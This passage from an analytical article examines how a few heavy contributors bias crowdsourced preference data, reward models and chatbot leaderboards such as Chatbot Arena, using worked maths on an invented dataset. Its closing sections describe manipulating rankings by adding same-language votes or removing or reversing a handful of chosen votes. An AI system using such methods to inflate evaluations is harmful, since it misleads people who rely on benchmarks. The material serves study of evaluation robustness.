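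Ebert's check for fraud doesn't settle the matter either. It flagged 31 accounts whose votes disagreed with the majority's so often that chance would produce as much disagreement less than once in 100,000 cases. Because the check only detects disagreement, an enthusiast with thousands of ordinary votes would pass. It also has little power to detect fraud by occasional voters, and half of the accounts cast 8 votes or fewer. An account that cast 8 votes, each against a 70% majority, wouldn't be flagged, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000.

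### Which releases identify contributors

Ebert could answer the question by giving the total number of votes cast by the 300 accounts. For Chatbot Arena, whether outsiders can calculate such a total depends on the release. The 33,000 conversations from 2023 include the text and a voter ID, so researchers can measure concentration and train a reward model on the same data. The August 2024 log has a hashed identifier for every vote but no prompts or answers, so researchers can use it to see how the leaderboard's votes were distributed among voters, but not to train a reward model.

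The July 2025 release contains the text of the conversations, but the main fields that LMArena lists don't include a voter ID. About 70% of its votes were the first in their session, whereas only 27% of votes on fixed pairs in the 2024 log were the first from their identifier. The two figures cover different periods and versions of the site, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many first votes in a session come from returning visitors.

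LMArena counted every vote in its leaderboard but used only the first vote of each session in some analyses, so that long sessions would not dominate them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes a July 2026 release from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, and keeps one decisive vote per conversation. This limits the weight of a long conversation, but someone who starts fifty conversations still counts fifty times. About 19% of the decisive votes came from a mode in which users chose the two models themselves, so a heavy contributor there could also decide which models were voted on.

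### Paid collection

Other preference datasets also depend on a limited group. Chiang and colleagues list Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements at 338,704 conversations from 143 people, so the average worker supplied 0.7% of the data. That is more than a hundred times the share of the average voter in Arena's top 1%, who cast 69 of 1.26 million votes.

The effective number of contributors cannot exceed the number of people, so for Anthropic's dataset it is at most 143, and only if everyone did the same amount of work. Even on the least favourable reading, Arena's 2023 release has about 180, from a tenth as many labels. By this measure, a volunteer site with some very heavy voters can still reflect more people's tastes than a paid project whose workers all label equally. The comparison treats each Arena address as one person, so it would be weaker if a few people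 had voted from many addresses.

The Gini coefficient could easily rank the two datasets in the opposite order, because a company can assign similar amounts of work to everyone it pays, while Arena's many one-time visitors raise its coefficient. The two totals for Anthropic's dataset don't show how evenly the 143 workers shared the labelling. If ten of them had done half of it, the effective number of workers would be at most 37.

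## How do heavy contributors' tastes enter a reward model?

Concentrated participation harms a reward model only when contributors' preferences differ. If they all agreed, the model would learn the same thing from ten people as from a thousand. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard preference model assumes everyone has the same preferences, since it applies the same probabilities to every labeler.

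Real annotators have different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. People clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of this was taste rather than carelessness, since over 75% of the disagreements involved things like an ambiguous prompt or how long and technical an answer should be. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second.

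Suppose each of the 10,000 labels in the invented dataset compares a short, plain answer (style A) with a long answer with headings (style B).

### How a label count becomes a pull on the score

Let d be the reward for style B minus the reward for style A, so that σ(d) is the model's probability that a contributor picks B. A label for B adds −log σ(d) to the loss, and a label for A adds −log σ(−d). The gradient of the loss therefore pushes d up by 1 − σ(d) for each B label and down by σ(d) for each A label.

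At the start, when d is 0, every label pushes d by 0.5. An occasional contributor with four labels for B pushes d up by 2, and a heavy contributor with 280 pushes it up by 140. Each push for B weakens as d rises, but the heavy contributor's total push stays 70 times as large as the occasional contributor's.

Training settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel:

(labels for B) × (1 − σ(d)) = (labels for A) × σ(d)

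Solving this gives σ(d) = (labels for B) / (all labels), so the model's probability for B ends up equal to B's share of the labels. The same result can be written in terms of people. If person i gives nᵢ of the N labels and picks B in a fraction pᵢ of them, then

σ(d) = Σ (nᵢ / N) × pᵢ

Each person's taste is weighted in proportion to their activity. The weight, nᵢ / N, is 2.8% for a heavy contributor in the invented dataset and 0.04% for an occasional one.

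Developers usually train on small random batches of labels, but this doesn't change each contributor's average share. A batch of 64 labels from the invented dataset contains, on average, 18 from the ten heaviest contributors.

### A Borda count with unequal ballots

With only two styles, the model follows the majority of labels. The result is less obvious for a reward model that has to score many outputs. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model, such as the labeller's identity. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on labels with hidden context ranks the outputs by Borda count, a voting rule.

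In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a last place one, and the candidate with the most points wins. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that ranking candidates by points gives the same order as ranking them by the average probability that a voter prefers them to a rival. For a reward model, an output's Borda count is that average probability.

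With many outputs, training adjusts each output's score until the wins the model predicts for it, summed over all its rivals, match its wins in the labels. An output that won more often needs a higher predicted total, so it gets a higher score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) expressed this balance as an exact equation in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. The fitted scores reproduce each output's average win rate in the data, apart from a correction for the penalty that keeps scores from growing too large.

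Both teams assume that people contribute equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply their theorem to a crowd of annotators on the condition that "agents are uniformly sampled", and Procaccia and colleagues' model picks an annotator uniformly at random for each comparison. On a volunteer site, a label picked at random comes from person i with probability nᵢ / N, where nᵢ is the number of labels that person gave and N is the total. The theorem still applies, but each person's ballot counts in proportion to nᵢ.

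This can change which output wins. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues with three outputs, here called X, Y and Z, 60% of people like X best but Y has the highest Borda count. The table applies their three types of voter to the invented dataset, with all ten heavy contributors among those who like X best.

| Order of preference | Share of people | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then Z | 60.4% | 71.2% |
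| Y, then Z, then X | 29.7% | 21.6% |
| Z, then Y, then X | 9.9% | 7.2% |

If each person counts once, X beats each rival 60.4% of the time. Y beats X only 39.6% of the time but beats Z 90.1% of the time, so it averages 64.9% and ranks first. If each label counts once, X's average rises to 71.2% and Y's falls to 60.8%, so X ranks first. Ten people have reversed the order, although in this case they favour the same option as the majority.

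The theorem assumes unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a network that can give any output any score. In practice, volunteers compare only a few outputs for each prompt, and the network has to generalize from similar ones. The Borda count therefore approximates how a trained model scores outputs.

Counting each person once would still leave a problem, because the Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no training method can always recover people's average rewards from unattributed labels, even with unlimited data from two people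 about two outputs. If B wins 60% of the labels, both people may lean slightly towards B, or one may strongly prefer B while the other prefers A.

### When heavy contributors share a taste

Suppose all ten heavy contributors and 40% of the regular and occasional contributors prefer style B to style A, and everyone always picks the style they prefer. Then 10 + 396 = 406 people prefer B, or 40.6%. But B gets 2,800 labels from the heavy contributors and 0.40 × 7,200 = 2,880 from everyone else, for a total of 5,680 labels, or 56.8%. The model therefore learns to score B 0.27 points above A. If each person's preference had counted equally, it would have scored B 0.38 points below A.

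This error is a bias, which means that it leans in one direction and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With ten times as many people in the same mix, B would still get 56.8% of the labels. The size of the bias follows from a short formula:

share of labels − share of people = covariance of activity and taste / average number of labels

The covariance is the average of nᵢ × pᵢ minus the product of their averages. Here it is 5.68 − 10 × 0.406 = 1.62, and dividing by the average of 10 labels gives a bias of 0.162, or 16.2 percentage points. If activity and taste are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however concentrated the labels are.

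B can win a majority of the labels even if the ten heavy contributors aren't unanimous. If 40% of the others prefer B, it wins 51.2% of the labels when eight of the ten prefer it and 48.4% when seven do. If all ten prefer B, it wins a majority as long as more than 30.6% of the others agree. In the 2024 Chatbot Arena log, where the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes, a unanimous top 1% would need 35.9% of the other votes for a majority.

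In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise conventional preference learning for favouring widely held opinions. With volunteer data, it favours the opinion with the most labels, which may not be the one most people hold.

A modest lead in the scores can then become a large change in behaviour. When developers train a chatbot on a reward model, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the best possible result under this penalty:

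new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ)

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot starts by using both styles equally often and τ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. B's lead of 0.27 multiplies its odds by about 15, so the chatbot ends up using B 94% of the time. If the scores counted each person once, it would use B 2% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves the chatbot in the same direction.

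Merging several people's rankings before training, as OpenAssistant did, strengthens the bias toward whichever style already has more labels. With two replies and three rankers, the merged order is the majority's choice. If rankers turn up in proportion to their activity, each favours B with probability 56.8%, so B wins at least two of the three votes about 60% of the time.

Heavy contributors could easily share tastes, because a project often finds its volunteers through a few channels. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large share of English messages in OpenAssistant to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source developers, and the many Spanish messages to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. The project's guidelines told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and to ignore length and their own beliefs. These instructions would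 have narrowed differences in taste to the extent that volunteers followed them, but more in style than in subject matter.

Whether the 16.2 points are an error depends on whose preferences the model should reflect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves this choice open, with options such as an average over everyone, the preferences of one subgroup, or a separate model for each person. A developer might want to satisfy people in proportion to how much they use a chatbot. If heavy contributors are also heavy users, B's share of the labels could be closer to that goal than its share of the people. However, training on pooled labels weights people by how many labels they contribute, whether or not the developer wants this.

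### When their tastes are unrelated

Now suppose that activity is unrelated to taste. Each person has their own probability of picking B, with an expected value of 0.40 for heavy and occasional contributors alike, so heavy contributors introduce no systematic bias. But there are only ten of them, and their average may differ from 0.40 by chance. Because they supply 28% of the labels, any such difference shifts the share of B choices in the whole dataset.

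The size of this random error depends on two quantities. Taste variance measures how much people's probabilities differ from one another, and label noise measures how much one person's labels vary around that person's own probability. A person's average over nᵢ labels misses 0.40 partly because of taste, with variance T, and partly because of noise, with variance L / nᵢ. Each person counts with weight nᵢ / N, and the variances of unrelated errors add up once each is multiplied by its squared weight:

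error variance = Σ (nᵢ / N)² × (T + L / nᵢ) = T × Σ nᵢ² / N² + L / N

The sum Σ nᵢ² / N² is one divided by the effective number of contributors, so

error variance = taste variance / effective number of contributors + label noise / number of labels

If people pick B with an average probability of 0.40 and a taste variance of 0.04, their probabilities typically differ from the average by 0.20, so many people pick B between 20% and 60% of the time. A single label then has a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from differences between people and 0.20 from label noise. The average and the taste variance are assumptions, not measurements.

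With an effective number of 106, the error variance is 0.04 / 106 + 0.20 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00040, so the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points. If all thousand people had given ten labels each, the variance would be 0.04 / 1,000 + 0.20 / 10,000 = 0.00006, and the standard error would be about 0.8 points. An analyst who treated the 10,000 labels as coming from 10,000 different people would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, a quarter of the true figure.

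Differences in taste between contributors account for 95% of the error in the concentrated dataset, so extra labels from the same people hardly reduce it. Doubling everyone's labels would leave the standard error at about 2.0 points, while doubling the number of people in each group would cut it to 1.4.

B's true support is 40%, ten points short of half. The table shows the probability that random error is large enough to close that gap, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

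| Tastes | Standard error | Chance that B wins the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, ten labels each | 0.8 points | practically zero |
| Unrelated, label counts as in the example | 2.0 points | below one in a million |
| Unrelated, and each person always picks the same style | 4.8 points | about 2% |
| Ten heavy contributors share one taste, set by chance | 5.7 points | about 4% |

If tastes are unrelated, B wins only if the error reaches five standard errors. Even if every person is completely consistent, which raises the taste variance to 0.24, B usually needs about eight of the ten heavy contributors to win. That many rarely prefer B by chance when only 40% of people do.

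In the last row, the ten heavy contributors act like a single person with 2,800 labels, for example because they all belong to one online community. The effective number of contributors drops to 12.5. Their shared taste could lean either way, so the error is random across many possible datasets, but a developer who has only one dataset can't distinguish it from a bias.

With the same assumed variances, the 2023 Chatbot Arena release would have a standard error between 0.5 and 1.5 points, because its effective number of voters is between 180 and 2,100. Anthropic's 143 paid workers would give a standard error of at least 1.7 points, even with ten times as many labels. If heavy voters on Chatbot Arena distort broad preferences at all, the cause is more likely to be tastes they share than tastes that are unrelated.

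The formula also assumes that a person's slips cancel out over many labels. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people's inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Slips that lean one way act like a taste in the formula, so more labels from the same person don't average them out.

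Labels from people with no opinion distort the result less. If the ten heavy contributors chose at random, B would get 0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 40% = 42.8% of the labels, which is about seven points short of half instead of ten.

### Who chooses the topics

Heavy contributors can also influence a model through the prompts they write. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Pick-a-Pic judge outputs for their own prompts, so someone who gives 280 labels largely decides what those 280 comparisons are about. OpenAssistant's volunteers rank replies to other people's prompts, but a lottery selects those prompts, so someone who submits many has more chances of having one selected.

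Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the gap between the model's probabilities and people's actual preferences, with each prompt and pair of outputs weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The weights make no difference if the network can match every preference exactly, but if it has to compromise, it fits the common comparisons best. The theorem gives no guarantee for comparisons that never occur, so the model has to extrapolate on topics that no volunteer raised.

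Averaging labels across topics can mislead a reward model even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose the ten heavy contributors, who supply 28% of the labels, ask only programming questions, for which everyone picks style B 90% of the time. On all other topics, everyone picks B 40% of the time. B then gets 0.28 × 90% + 0.72 × 40% = 54% of the labels. A model with one fixed score per style would favour B's long answers under headings on every topic, even though people usually prefer A outside programming. A network that also takes the prompt as input could learn to score B higher for programming and A higher elsewhere. Real reward models do take the prompt as input, but how well they separate topics depends on the network and the data.

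A chatbot leaderboard gives each chatbot a single score, so it cannot separate performance by topic or language. Fleisig and colleagues tested how this could be exploited, using a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. They found the language in which a given chatbot ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, none of which had to be dishonest. They report that this and two other ways of manipulating a ranking can each lift a chatbot by up to 15 to 20 places. A heavy contributor who always writes in one language unintentionally skews the ranking in the same way, though with far fewer votes.

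Narrow topics also lack the protection that a large crowd gives against unrelated tastes. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 labels concern home brewing, and one enthusiast gave 280 of them while 55 occasional contributors gave four each. The effective number of contributors for that topic is about 3, and with the same taste variance and label noise the standard error is 11 points. A ten-point margin on home brewing is less than one standard error, so the enthusiast's taste can easily decide the model's style on that topic, even if the dataset as a whole reflects the majority.

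## Do trained models pick up the habits of their most active annotators?

When a model is trained on pooled labels, a heavy contributor's taste should count in proportion to the number of labels that person supplied. Neural networks could depart from this by smoothing over one person's quirks, or by fitting them so closely that they in effect learn who produced each example. The most direct evidence dates from 2019 and concerns paid workers who wrote text, so it applies only by analogy to volunteers who compare AI answers.

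### Models that recognise their writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for training and testing models on language understanding. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to tell which. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. In each experiment, the researchers further trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on one of the datasets.

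| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Workers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the five most active | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's ID | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's ID | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy change on five groups of unseen, less active writers | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |

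To test whether knowing who wrote an example helps a model answer it correctly, the researchers added a code identifying the writer to the start of every example. The code should help only if writers' habits are related to the answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, but the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A model may be able to identify the writer from the text, without the code. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to label each example as the work of one of the five most active workers or "other". They scored it with F1, which is 1 when the model finds all of a worker's examples and credits that worker with nobody else's. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most active OpenBookQA worker, who wrote 24% of that dataset. They stayed below 0.5 for MNLI, where the most active worker wrote under 10%. Workers who wrote more were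 easier to recognise, presumably because the model was trained on more of their text.

In the last experiment, the researchers removed all of the chosen workers' examples from BERT's training data, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. They did this for each of the five most active workers and for five groups of five workers who had written little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 16.7 points on average. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half of them. Some of these test sets were tiny. One group, for which accuracy fell by 23.3 points, had written 0.8% of OpenBookQA, or about 44 questions, so a single question accounted for more than two percentage points of accuracy.

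Accuracy could also drop because the unseen workers wrote harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a worker's examples into the training set while keeping its total size constant. If a worker's questions were simply hard, training on a few of them shouldn't help much with the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most active workers in both question datasets, but barely changed in MNLI. The gains are good evidence that BERT was learning individual habits. But the researchers ran this check only on the most active workers. The large, consistent drops were for people who wrote little, so harder questions could still explain part of those drops.

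Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it is far larger and less concentrated. A comparison of only three datasets can't separate the effects of size and concentration, or rule out that the task itself made the difference.

The workers in these experiments wrote the text the model learned from, whereas a preference label is a single click. But on Chatbot Arena and Pick-a-Pic, the person who clicks also wrote the prompt. A model could learn to associate prompts worded in a certain way with a preference for long answers, even without seeing user IDs. OpenAssistant's rankers mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, so the wording of a prompt would give a model much less information about the ranker.

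### Why a random test set hides the problem

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of labels held back from training. If they hold back 10% of the invented dataset, each heavy contributor has about 28 labels in the test set and 252 in the training set. Even when a test label comes from an occasional contributor, there is a 99.9% chance that the training set contains another label from the same person. A random test therefore measures how well the model predicts the choices of people whose labels it was trained on, weighted by how many labels each person gave.

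In the earlier case, all ten heavy contributors and 40% of everyone else prefer long answers (style B). If a network can distinguish the heavy contributors' prompts from the rest, it might favour B on those prompts and the short style A elsewhere. Otherwise, it might favour B everywhere, because B has 56.8% of the labels.

| Network | Accuracy on a random test | Accuracy on new people, one label each |
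|---|---|---|
| Recognises heavy contributors' prompts | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Recognises nobody | 56.8% | 40.6% |

The random test flatters both networks, by 12 and 16 points. It also hides that the second network goes against most people's taste.

Geva and colleagues recommend a contributor-disjoint test, in which the people who supply the test data supply none of the training data. This detects a network that has learned to recognise individuals, but not necessarily the second network. If developers hold out a random 10% of people with all their labels, the test set will typically include one heavy contributor with 280 of its 1,000 labels, and the second network will score 56.8% again. To detect it, the test must also count each person equally. Pick-a-Pic's test set does that, but it probably isn't contributor-disjoint.

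### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments as designed on a current model. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of scoring output as reward models, and repeated each set-up 30 times.

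For raters already in the training data, adding the rater's ID improved predictions on new texts far more than adding age, gender, race and education did. Neither made more than a negligible difference for new raters. The gain from demographic details for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of details, so the model was probably using that combination as a substitute ID.

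These results support Geva and colleagues' conclusions that personal habits are regular enough for a model to learn and that what it learns about one person doesn't transfer to other people. They can't show whether a model would identify raters without being given their IDs, because the raters hadn't written the texts. IDs also don't always help. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which a model with IDs did worse than one with the text alone.

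In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), researchers train a separate add-on to a language model for each annotator, using that person's labels and written explanations. Because this imitation is deliberate, the study doesn't test whether a model trained on pooled data picks up the same habits by accident.

### Reward models and differing tastes

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using only the five people who had given the most labels. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 49% of the comparisons. Even so, a single reward model trained on their pooled labels predicted their choices about as well as a separate model for each person.

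Separate models probably had little to gain because the five heavy contributors had similar tastes, each agreeing with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the other labellers shared those tastes, because the researchers left them out. If they didn't, the five would produce a bias that doesn't average out.

Dong and colleagues simulated eight users, taking their preferences from existing reward models. One user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model trained on all users' pooled data failed to capture that user's preferences, but a model trained on that user's data alone captured them. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be with people.

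Tuning a reward model to one simulated user's preferences also lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, but these scores stayed largely stable with the Reddit summaries. An individual's labels can therefore change more than style, at least when they make up all of the new training data.

A pooled reward model may also exaggerate a narrow majority. In theory, the gap between two scores should shrink as the labels approach an even split, so the 56.8% majority in the invented dataset should give B a lead of only 0.27. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B reward models using each annotator's label as a separate training example, then tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The score gaps were similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair. If that holds for volunteer data, a small group that decides a narrow majority could give its preferred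 response a clearly higher score.

### Changing whose labels count

If labels from different people produce similar models, it matters little who the heavy contributors are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings from different social groups produce similar models. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers, so there were no heavy contributors. They trained separate chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from each group using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot from preferences without a separate reward model.

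Chatbots trained on liberal participants' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, chatbots trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points. Chatbots trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

These gaps come from replacing all the training ratings with another group's. Heavy contributors supply only part of a dataset, so removing them should usually change a model less. They could still matter more than these numbers suggest if their ratings are unusually similar. People within each of Ali and colleagues' groups agreed only modestly about toxicity, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Enthusiasts from one online forum might agree much more.

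Other researchers have adjusted each annotator's influence according to estimated quality. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training, using MultiPref, a preference dataset with IDs for its 227 annotators. Compared with treating all annotators alike, this raised a Llama 3 8B chatbot's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%, and a Mistral 7B chatbot's from 26.4% to 28.8%. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes training only on attentive users, whom it identifies by how often they prefer the stronger of two models. Both approaches sort people by quality rather than by how much they contribute, so neither isolates the effect of heavy contributors.

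Habits that a reward model picks up from annotators may not fully carry over to the chatbot trained on it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured which principles annotators put first when two conflict, for example when an accurate answer would alarm a patient. They found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely match the annotators' priorities, but that training a chatbot on those reward models may not be enough to pass the priorities on. They analyzed annotators as a group, so their results don't show whether one person's priorities would carry over to the reward model or the chatbot.

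### Tracing a score back to a labeller

Retraining a model without each contributor in turn would be slow. Influence functions estimate the result from a single training run. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The influence of one training label on the model's error over a trusted set of examples is

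influence = −(gradient of the trusted-set loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

The last gradient is the direction in which this label pushes the network's parameters. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves, and its inverse converts the push into an estimated change in the parameters. The first gradient converts that change into a change in error. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would increase the model's error on the trusted set.

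Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find biased labels. They took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's paid workers had labelled and altered 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate test, they altered 4.17% to favour flattering answers. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked an altered label above an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that rank labels.

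The researchers also tried the method on the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The trusted set favoured concise answers, so the method targeted a particular bias. The choice of trusted set matters a good deal, as detection fell to 0.620 when the researchers used one from a different dataset.

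The same calculation could measure a person's influence by adding up the influences of all their labels. Nobody appears to have published this for real contributors. It would take fairly little computing time, since Min and colleagues needed about 11 hours to prepare 100,000 labels and 92 seconds to compute the influences. The sum would be less reliable for heavy contributors, because the formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one label, and removing someone who supplied 2.8% of the dataset is a much larger change. It could still show which contributors are worth testing by fully retraining the model without their labels.

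### The experiment that OpenAssistant still lacks

Kilcher and colleagues called for research into the effect of uneven contributions "when given a clear, general task". That condition matters because clear instructions might keep heavy contributors' tastes out of their labels. No published study since then appears to have trained a reward model on this data with and without its heavy contributors, though a little-noticed one may exist.

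The project's own results don't show whether trained models pick up the habits of their most active annotators. Training a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot against the reward model raised its average on a set of standard language tests from 68.03 to 68.51 and lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. The whole reward model changed these scores so little that they're unlikely to reveal the effect of a few contributors, so the comparison has to measure preferences directly.

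A convincing experiment would begin by setting aside about 1,000 contributors for testing, with one label from each. Researchers would then train reward models on three versions of the remaining data:

- all the labels
- the labels without those of the most active 1%
- the labels without an equal number from other people, on prompts with similar topics and languages

The third version is needed because a model trained on less data usually gets worse, whoever supplied the data, and removing heavy contributors also removes their favourite topics. Each version would need several training runs, since two runs on identical data can differ. The main results would be how often each model agrees with the held-out annotators and how often the models prefer different responses.

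In the invented dataset, removing the ten heavy contributors would lower B's share of the labels from 56.8% to 40%, so the model would switch to favouring A, and its agreement with new people would rise from 40.6% to 59.4%. Removing 2,800 of the other contributors' labels instead would raise B's share to about 63%, and the model would still favour B.

Real effects are likely to be smaller. If two models choose different winners on 10% of pairs, a test with 1,000 people has a standard error of about one percentage point on the difference in agreement. It could barely detect a two-point effect and would miss a half-point one. Researchers could then train a chatbot on each reward model to see whether any difference carries over to the chatbots.

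Outsiders can't run this test on the public OpenAssistant data, because it doesn't identify who ranked the replies. They would need the individual rankings, if anyone still has them. Pick-a-Pic is more practical to start with, because its judgements have user IDs and its 6,394 users are enough to set 1,000 aside. MultiPref also has the necessary IDs, but a test with its 227 annotators could detect only large effects.

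## How few votes can change a ranking?

Recomputing a leaderboard is a quicker way to study the influence of a few labels than retraining a reward model. Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but needs only one score per chatbot, so a personal computer can recompute it within minutes after a researcher removes, reverses or adds votes. Several teams have done this with the votes that LMSYS published. Changing a ranking took anywhere from one vote to several thousand, depending mostly on how close the chatbots' scores were and whether the researchers picked the votes for their effect.

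### Close scores

On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, while a 15-point lead means winning only 52.2% of direct votes. Critics pointed out that two copies of the same chatbot had received different scores, 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the scores had margins of error between 18 and 27 points, so their ranges overlapped. It would take about 2,100 votes between the two chatbots for a 15-point lead to reach two standard errors.

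Suppose the 10,000 labels in the invented dataset are votes on 20 chatbots, and every pair meets about equally often. Each chatbot then appears in about 1,000 votes, and the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the order of the win counts. If the leader won 600 votes and the runner-up 596, reversing three votes in which the leader beat the runner-up would swap their places, with 597 wins to 599. Chance alone makes the gap between them vary by about 22 votes. Even if the two chatbots would average 600 and 596 wins over many sets of 10,000 votes from the same crowd, the runner-up would finish ahead in about 43% of those sets.

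The ten heavy contributors supply 280 of each chatbot's 1,000 votes. If a shared taste raised the runner-up's win rate in those votes by five percentage points, the runner-up would gain 14 wins, more than enough to take first place.

### Removing and reversing votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal changes the top of a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used influence functions to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two chatbots. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and recomputed the ranking exactly. The changes they report are therefore real, but the search can miss others.

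In a release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 chatbots, removing two votes changed the leader. GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, had lost those votes to chatbots in 43rd and 45th place. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview.

Upsets, in which a weak chatbot beats a strong one, have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit. If a strong chatbot is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, each win pushes its score up by 0.05 and each loss pushes it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen wins. People with unusual tastes and people who click the wrong button probably produce more upsets than typical voters.

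A ranking can be fragile even when the voters aren't fickle. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top of an NBA ranking, and that removing 9 of 49,938 votes changed the leader of an Arena ranking in which an AI judge had done the voting. The sturdiest ranking came from MT-bench, where changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). The researchers suggest that this was due to MT-bench's expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench ranks only six chatbots, and their scores may simply be further apart.

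Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested reversing and adding votes as well as removing them. On the same Arena release, they changed the leader by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to remove only two, so these counts depend on the method and are best read as rough.

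The votes had to be picked for their effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the ranking barely moved. Even 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage left most of it intact. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, fell to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of chatbots switched order.

In the approximate ranking that Chiang and colleagues describe, Arena places one chatbot below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied a similar standard, counting a swap only if the lower chatbot's whole interval ended up above its rival's, which took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary below 22nd place on Arena, for example, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one. Huang, Shen and colleagues still found leaderboards where a chatbot no longer held first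 place alone after they removed a small fraction of votes.

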